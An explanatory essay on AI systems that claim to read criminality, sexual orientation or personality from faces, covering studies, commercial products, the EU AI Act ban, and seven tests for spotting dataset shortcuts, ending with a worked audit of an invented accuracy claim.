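The closest thing to a properly matched comparison comes from two economists, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024). In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, they trained a network on defendants' mug shots to predict whether a judge would jail them before trial. The defendants all came from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and everyone in both classes had been arrested, so the network couldn't succeed just by telling mug shots from other kinds of photograph.

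The mug shot alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. Predictable variation is the part that all the available information together can explain. If that part were 10 per cent of the total, the mug shot would explain up to 5 per cent. Because the label is a judge's decision, the result is evidence about which defendants judges jail, not about who committed a crime.

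Alshahrani and colleagues describe another 2024 study, by James and colleagues, that took its images only from FER2013, a collection that labels faces by emotion and has no information about crime. If James and colleagues derived their "criminal" label from expressions, a high score would show only that the program could recognise those expressions.

Other recent work also relies on expression. *A Data-Theoretic Approach to Identifying Violent Facial Expressions in Social Crime Contexts* (2023) presents a network that supposedly detects whether someone intends to commit a crime. This would require photographs of people known to have that intention, like photograph B in Bowyer and colleagues' thought experiment, and an angry or violent expression is a poor substitute. Scientific Reports, a large mainstream journal, has also published work on the topic, *Criminal emotion detection framework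 using convolutional neural network for public safety* by Raval, Jadav and colleagues (2025).

### Documented and feared uses

Companies already sell software that they say can read character from faces. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* describes Faception, an Israeli start-up whose product supposedly scans faces in video to find terrorists, professional poker players and people with a high IQ. This description isn't evidence that any police force has acted on the product's scores. The Harrisburg researchers said they were looking for partners, but the news reports don't name any.

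Consumer apps are easier to check. The McGill article's author gave one app a photograph of his neutral face, and it compared him to a bear with a "choleric-melancholic" temperament. When he smiled, in the same clothes and lighting, it compared him to a "sanguine-phlegmatic" horse. The app evidently treated a passing expression as a sign of lasting character, though one test of one app proves little about other products.

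The BBC mentions the wrongful arrest of a Black man in the United States after a false facial recognition match. Although facial recognition tries to identify people, not judge their character, the case shows that police may act on a computer's mistake. An alibi can easily expose a mistaken identification, but someone whom a program labels a likely future criminal has no comparable way to prove it wrong.

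The main fear is that a criminality classifier would direct suspicion at people who resemble those the police have already arrested, and that the resulting arrests would make it seem accurate. Suppose a program flags 10,000 people in a city and passes over another 10,000, and 500 people in each group have committed a crime. If police investigate 30 per cent of the flagged group and 10 per cent of the other, and catch every offender they investigate, they arrest 150 flagged people and 50 others. Three quarters of the people arrested had been flagged, even though flagged people were no more likely to have committed a crime. If the makers retrained the program on these arrests, it would learn the same pattern more strongly.

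An employer could cause a similar harm by rejecting applicants with high scores. They would have little chance to show the program was wrong about them, and the employer would never find out.

### What the law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has forbidden anyone to sell or use an AI system that relies solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics to predict whether they will commit a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

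A program that predicted offending from a face alone would almost certainly fall under this ban. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including their likely behaviour, and the program would have no facts about a crime to support its answer. The European Commission explained in guidelines published in February 2025 that a system can escape the ban only if additional information plays a real and substantial part in the assessment, so a vendor could not avoid it by adding a token question. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act mainly concerned other rules and did not seek to remove this one.

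The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university could still train a criminality classifier and publish the results. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the Act's ban concerns the risk of committing a crime, a vendor might argue that it doesn't cover a program marketed only as recognising people who already have convictions. A separate ban on using biometric data to infer sensitive traits covers race, political opinions and sexual orientation, among others, but does not mention criminality.

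In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) proposed a much broader ban in the United States, covering software that infers character, abilities or future behaviour from people's bodies. They suggested that lawmakers could declare such products unfair and deceptive under consumer-protection law, restrict them through biometric privacy laws, or prohibit them in places open to the public. A deception claim is strongest when a product doesn't work. But Stark and Hutson also want lawmakers to reject these systems as oppressive and unjust, and that objection would remain even if a vendor removed every shortcut and the product still scored above chance.

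## Tests that tell reading a face from recognising a dataset

An evaluator can test a claim such as "92 per cent accurate" in seven steps, starting with the easiest. Checking the labels and listing the sources requires only the dataset's records, while the later steps require new classifiers or new photographs. A bad result at any step is a reason to doubt the claim, even if the other results are good, because a good result rules out only the fault that its step can detect.

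### Tracing the labels

The evaluator begins by tracing a sample of the labels back to a diagnosis, a court record or a birth certificate. If nobody can do this, high accuracy is not evidence about the trait.

Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) says that more than a dozen papers since 2023 have reported AI models that predict blood type from fingerprints with high accuracy. Researchers in Australia say the images seem to come from a single collection that contains no information about blood type. If someone had assigned the labels at random, the models should have done no better than chance on new prints. Wu and Zhang's programs did no better than chance with random labels. Perhaps the fingerprint models scored well because the images for each blood group were processed differently, or because copies of the same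 print were in both the training and test sets.

Publishers have retracted dozens of papers over a similar problem with a dataset of faces. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism and built a dataset of more than 2,900 faces, half of them labelled autistic. In The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop points out that nobody can confirm a child's diagnosis without identifying the child. When that article appeared, Springer Nature had retracted five publications based on the dataset and planned to retract 33 more. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* reports that the publisher has now retracted all 38. For Better Science's *burt this bloke wont kaggle* (2026) lists two others, which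 PLOS One retracted and removed in December 2025.

Springer Nature acted because of missing consent and unreliable data, and did not claim to have found a shortcut. There may well be one, because its head of research integrity said the comparison pictures came from across the internet. Bishop thought the varied lighting and poses would make any real facial differences harder to detect, which is true if both groups vary in the same way. But if autism websites tend to use a particular kind of picture, the variation makes the labels easier to predict.

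Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes a stroke-detection model trained on web pictures from a folder called "droopy", which included pictures of celebrities. A face in a web picture may droop for a reason other than stroke, or the camera may have caught an awkward moment.

A classifier can learn a shortcut even when its labels are accurate. If everyone in the NIST mugshots had been guilty, Hashemi and Hall's network could still have classified them by recognising the scans instead of reading the faces.

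### Listing the sources

Next, the evaluator counts how many images with each label came from each source. Let *p*ₛ be the share of "criminal" images that came from source *s*, and *q*ₛ the share of "non-criminal" images that did. With classes of equal size, a program that recognised only the source could reach an accuracy of

½ Σ max(*p*ₛ, *q*ₛ).

This is 100 per cent if no source supplied both classes, and 50 per cent if both classes have the same mix of sources.

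Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper that uses machine learning to predict labels for images if the images with different labels come entirely from different sources. They would also apply this rule to kinship datasets in which both faces in each related pair come from the same photograph.

The rule is necessary because a program that reads the trait and one that recognises the source would give the same answer for every image in such a collection, so no analysis of the answers could tell the two programs apart.

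But satisfying the rule is not enough. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 police photographs of "criminals" and 1,000 web portraits of "non-criminals", and replaces ten of the portraits with police photographs of people who have no record. The study now satisfies the rule, but a classifier that recognised only the source of each photograph would still be 99.5 per cent accurate.

Experiments confirm that a partial match between label and source can matter. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned a JPEG compression setting to each class in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject, and varied the share of images that followed this assignment. As the share rose, the trained networks became more sensitive to compression. A weak match caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on the original photographs, but the loss grew gradually as the match strengthened,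 with no sharp boundary at 100 per cent.

The rule also does not cover what the labels mean. Ludwig and Mullainathan's mug shots satisfy it because all the defendants came from one county, but the labels recorded judges' decisions. A list of sources can also hide differences within a source. If a police force photographed convicted people in prison and everyone else at the station, a researcher might list both sets as "police".

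### Scoring the suspected cue alone

A cue-only baseline uses only the suspected shortcut to make its predictions. One such baseline for KinFaceW used average colour, and Dawson and colleagues built another that detected whether two faces came from the same photograph. If a cue-only baseline scores about as well as the claimed system, the system's accuracy is poor evidence that it can read faces.

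A survey can provide the baseline without any photographs. Kosinski and Wang, in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, trained a program on pictures from a US dating website. In response, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. If one of two women is a lesbian and the other is straight, guessing which is which based only on who wears eyeshadow would be right 63 per cent of the time. Seven yes/no questions, including ones about makeup, hair length and glasses, raised this to 70 per cent.

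They report that the program scored 71 per cent for women and 81 per cent for men on the same kind of choice. The questionnaire nearly matched the program for women, but they give no questionnaire score for men. The people surveyed were not the people in the photographs, so the comparison shows only how the program could have scored 71 per cent.

A low score on any baseline rules out only the cue that baseline tests. A program that fails when given only brightness might still succeed when given sharpness.

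### Withholding the image from multimodal models

An evaluator can test a multimodal model that answers questions about pictures by removing the picture and leaving the question. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with four models and six benchmarks, and the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy. On a medical benchmark with five possible answers, where guessing would give 20 per cent, GPT-5.1 was right 65.5 per cent of the time with the images and 43.9 per cent without them.

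They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. The model received no X-rays, but it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. An evaluator who words the test this way may underestimate how much a model can get from the text, so it is better to send the original question unchanged.

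*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a good result, in which a model passed 53.6 per cent of 522 visual tasks with the images and 6.6 per cent without them. Without images, it passed only four tasks on all three attempts, so most of its other successes without them were probably luck. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a test of models in Polish, adds a check in which the model receives the image and the possible answers but no question. High accuracy on this check would mean that the possible answers reveal too much about the correct one.

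Asadi and colleagues suggest deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed between 74 and 77 per cent of three benchmarks. But some of those questions were probably sound. If three models guessed independently among five answers, at least one would be right on

1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent

of the questions, even if the text contained no clues. Repeating each question several times, as in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, would help to separate clues from lucky guesses.

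### Masking the face or blurring it

An evaluator can test an ordinary classifier by removing the face from each picture and retraining the classifier on what remains. If it still does well, it must be using something outside the face. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) show in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that even the edges of a photograph can reveal who made the camera. They covered the central 95 per cent of each photograph and tested 47 networks that turn images into lists of numbers. From these numbers, a simple classifier could still identify the camera's maker more often than chance. The best results were above 30 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing among nine makers.

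Cropping photographs to the face tests whether a classifier relies on the background. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) used AI models to alter photographs into "gay" and "straight" versions, then tested whether a classifier could tell them apart. Cropping hardly changed the separability score, which was 0.85, compared with 0.52 for control groups. The researchers concluded that the signal came mainly from the face. But the mouths in the two sets also differed in width and in how far they were open, so the classifier may have relied on expression, which cropping does not remove.

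Blurring removes the shapes of the facial features and leaves the broad pattern of colour. Leuner (2018) used it in *A Replication Study*, which repeated Kosinski and Wang's work with 20,910 dating photographs. Leuner labelled people "gay" or "straight" by the gender they said they were seeking. One program used a face-recognition network, and another used only the positions of facial landmarks. A third received each face blurred to a 5 by 5 grid of coloured squares, or 75 numbers. The table gives the AUC for a single picture of each person.

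| Input | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp face crop | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Landmark positions | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 5-by-5 blurred face | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the abstract, these figures appear as accuracies of 63 and 72 per cent. Leuner describes calculating each AUC from the program's final classifications, which gives the same number as accuracy when the classes are equal in size. The program did barely better than chance when the face was reduced further, to a single average colour.

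The program given blurred faces beat guessing by 13 percentage points for men and 22 for women, compared with 18 and 27 for the program given sharp faces. A program can therefore get most of the improvement over guessing without seeing the shape of a nose or jaw. The two programs may have used different information, so these results don't show that the one given sharp faces got most of its accuracy from colour.

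A face reduced to twenty-five coloured squares can still show skin tone, lipstick, a dark beard or roughly how wide the face is, so a classifier that works on such images isn't necessarily relying on an artefact. Leuner suggests that the colour differences could come from studio lighting, editing or the compression used by different websites, but also from makeup or a biological difference in brightness, which aren't accidents of photography.

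Leuner's classifiers may well have learned to recognise the website a photograph came from. Every photograph of a straight person came from Leuner's Site A. That site had too few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for gay women. These supplied 90 per cent of the downloaded photographs of gay men and 93 per cent of those of gay women. If the final dataset kept these proportions, which Leuner doesn't report, a classifier could reach about 95 per cent accuracy for men and 96 per cent for women by recognising the site alone. The dataset still satisfies Bowyer and colleagues' rule, because Site A supplied photographs of both gay and straight people.

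The programs scored far below 95 per cent, so they evidently did not recognise the sites perfectly. Running the blurred test on Site A alone would show whether they recognised the sites at all. Leuner had downloaded 11,030 photographs of gay men and 5,951 of gay women from that site, although filtering would have removed some.

Kosinski and Wang list Leuner's study as a successful replication. It confirmed that programs can sort dating photographs this way, but left open how much of the ability comes from facial structure. The studies also differed in some details, with Kosinski and Wang's program doing better with men and Leuner's with women. The outline of the face was among the most useful features in the original study and among the least useful in Leuner's.

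A low score on blurred faces would not have shown that the dataset was free of shortcuts either, because blurring can hide differences in sharpness and compression as well as facial detail. Stojnić and colleagues found that adding blur during training made networks much less sensitive to image processing but had little effect on their sensitivity to the camera.

### Trying another dataset

In a cross-dataset test, the evaluator runs the trained classifier unchanged on photographs that other people collected. Near-chance accuracy counts against the claim that the classifier reads faces. So does a result like that of Bowyer and colleagues, whose classifier labelled 63 per cent of volunteers "criminal".

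A classifier that does read faces can still lose accuracy on a new dataset if the people in it are older or come from a different country. A high score doesn't prove that the classifier reads faces, because the new dataset may contain the same shortcut. For example, a program that separates Chinese police photographs from web portraits might separate French police photographs from web portraits just as well.

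The most informative second dataset reverses which photo source goes with which label. For a criminality classifier, it would contain police photographs of people with no record and web portraits of people with convictions. A classifier that recognises the source would score below 50 per cent, a result that is hard to explain any other way.

Ramos and colleagues used this kind of reversal with pictures of objects. In one arrangement, the reference pictures of the correct object had the same processing as the test picture, and in the other, the reference pictures of the wrong objects did. The gap in accuracy between the two measures how much the processing affects the answer.

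### Twins and group photographs

Testing whether faces carry any signal requires people who differ in the label but whose photographs were taken in the same way. Bowyer and colleagues think criminality classifiers are bound to fail, but suggest two designs for researchers who disagree. One uses pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. The other pairs a person who has a record with the most similar-looking person without one in the same group photograph, such as a picture of a sports team.

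The twin design would be an especially hard test for Lombroso's idea of the born criminal. Identical twins have almost the same genes, so a program that read only inherited facial structure should pick the criminal twin about 50 per cent of the time. A higher score would have to come from something else, such as a scar, a change in weight, an expression or the photograph itself. The researcher would need comparable pictures of both twins, ideally from before the crime, because comparing one twin's mugshot with the other's holiday photo would bring back the source confound.

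Finding enough twins would be difficult. The usual margin of error on *n* pairs is about 1/√*n*, so distinguishing 53 per cent from 50 would take about 1,100 pairs.

A group photograph gives both people the same camera, date and compression, and similar lighting, but their expressions and positions in the frame can still differ. Matching could also add a cue, because the person who looks most like someone else in a group will often have a fairly typical face. The people without records might then look more typical only because of how the researcher chose them. A classifier could learn this difference, and a researcher might mistake it for the "law of normality" that Wu and Zhang reported.

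A dummy run would reveal this fault. The researcher picks a random person without a record from each photograph, finds that person's closest match in the same way, and trains a classifier to tell which of the two was picked first. If the classifier does better than chance, the matching procedure itself is creating a detectable difference between the people picked first and their matches.

Researchers can also keep the subject the same and change the camera. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Researchers could similarly photograph volunteers with both a police camera and an ordinary one. If a criminality classifier often labelled the two photos of a volunteer differently, the camera would be affecting its answers.

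If a classifier does no better than chance on enough well-matched pairs, that is strong evidence against the claim that it reads kinship or criminality from faces. Better accuracy would still not show that a program can detect who committed a crime, because convictions may reflect a bias against stern-looking people.

### Sealing the test set

Testing many programs on the same images and picking the best can make a useless program appear to work. If a team tries 100 useless programs on 200 balanced test images, each should score about 50 per cent, but the best will score about 59 per cent on average. With only three programs, the best would average about 53 per cent.

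Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend that an independent organiser keep the test images and accept only a few submissions. If a program is much less accurate on the organiser's images than on its makers' own test set, they probably tuned it too closely to that set. If its accuracy is similar on both, it may still be using a shortcut, because images from the same collection share the same cues, such as hats. The organiser's test is most useful when it consists of matched pairs.

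### What saliency maps leave open

Researchers often respond to doubts about shortcuts with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that most influence a network's answer. A map can count against the claim that the network reads the face if it highlights a collar or the corner of the frame. If it highlights the eyes and lips, the network may be using the shape of the lips, a smile, lipstick or the sharpness of the edge where the lips meet the skin. Blur and compression affect the whole image, but they may be easiest to detect at strong edges, and many of a face's strongest edges are around the eyes and mouth.

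*Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) describes a system trained to predict personality types from faces, with a map for each trait. The maps concentrated on the eyes, nose and mouth, and most pairs of maps had correlations above 0.90. Because the maps are so similar, the locations they highlight can't explain what differences the network found between the faces. The researchers warn that the maps are evidence only about the model.

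A network trained to recognise people can still capture their facial expressions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a test that the researcher Tom White ran on the network Kosinski and Wang used. A simple classifier using that network's measurements could tell a happy face from a neutral one 92 per cent of the time.

Newer methods search for shortcuts more directly, but most work best when the shortcut is a separate object. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes small patches of an image one at a time and checks whether the important ones lie on the object of interest. In a tight face crop, nearly every patch lies on the face, so this check would not distinguish a classifier that relies on a smile from one that relies on a jawline.

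*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automatically finds concepts that a network relies on but that rarely accompany the object in an unbiased collection. It found that one network associated graffiti with freight cars and bird feeders with hummingbirds. Applying this method to criminality would require an unbiased collection of faces, which the published studies lacked.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a network's answer back to regions of the training images. To test the method, the researchers added a small patch to training images of dogs as a shortcut, then added the same patch to pictures of ships. A network that had learned the shortcut should label those ships as dogs, and the method should highlight the patch in the training images. The method could expose a watermark on police photographs, but it would probably help less with a scanner's limited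 range of greys, which affects the whole picture.

Changing a suspected cue usually gives better evidence than a map does. Leuner tried this with two portraits each of three people, who changed their glasses, facial hair or makeup and the camera angle between portraits. All three programs gave both portraits of each person the same label. This is weak evidence that the programs did not rely on those cues, but Leuner notes that the two portraits had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes, which could also have kept the labels the same.

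### Auditing an invented claim

Suppose a company says its program can recognise people convicted of burglary from their faces with 92 per cent accuracy. The program labelled 1,840 of 2,000 test images correctly, and the images came from two sources.

| Source | "Convicted" | "Not convicted" |
|---|---|---|
| Police photographs | 900 | 100 |
| Company websites | 100 | 900 |

An evaluator runs the seven tests in order and gets these results.

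| Test | Result | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 18 per cent of a "convicted" sample and 2 per cent of a "not convicted" sample are wrong | A perfect detector of convictions would score about 90 per cent, so 92 is suspicious |
| Sources | Recognising the source would give 90 per cent | The study satisfies the publication rule, but the source could explain nearly all of the score |
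| Cue-only baseline | Brightness and sharpness alone give 86 per cent | A program can score 86 per cent without comparing facial features |
| Masked faces | 81 per cent | The surroundings also reveal the label, though the company's program may not have used them |
| Another dataset | 54 per cent on 1,000 driving-licence photographs | Most of the accuracy depends on the original collection |
| Matched pairs | 212 of 400 correct, or 53 per cent | The result fits both guessing and a weak link |
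| Sealed test | 1,024 of 2,000 pairs correct, or 51.2 per cent | Any ability to choose between such pairs is probably small |

The evaluator checked 200 labels in each class, so the 90 per cent ceiling has a margin of error of about three points. The label check alone therefore can't show that the program uses something other than convictions.

Breaking down the original score by source shows that the program was right about 1,760 of the 1,800 images whose label was the usual one for their source, but about only 80 of the other 200, or 40 per cent. It gave most of those 200 their source's usual label instead.

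The driving-licence test included 500 people with a burglary conviction and 500 without. The program flagged 70 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second, an accuracy of 54 per cent. The margin of error is about three points, so the program probably did slightly better than chance. A difference in age or sex between the groups could explain this.

The evaluator built the matched pairs from one office's licence photographs, matching people for age, sex, ancestry and year, and also retrained the program on other pairs of the same kind. Without retraining, the program might have scored poorly only because it had learned to recognise police photographs, even if the faces did hold information.

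The margin of error on 400 pairs was about five points, so the evaluator tested the retrained program on a larger sealed set of 2,000 pairs and allowed one submission. The margin on that test was 2.2 points, and the result is consistent with a true accuracy between 49.0 and 53.4 per cent. Any signal the retrained program found in these faces was too weak to distinguish from chance, and the evidence no longer supports the company's claim. The evaluator still can't conclude that appearance has no connection with burglary convictions.
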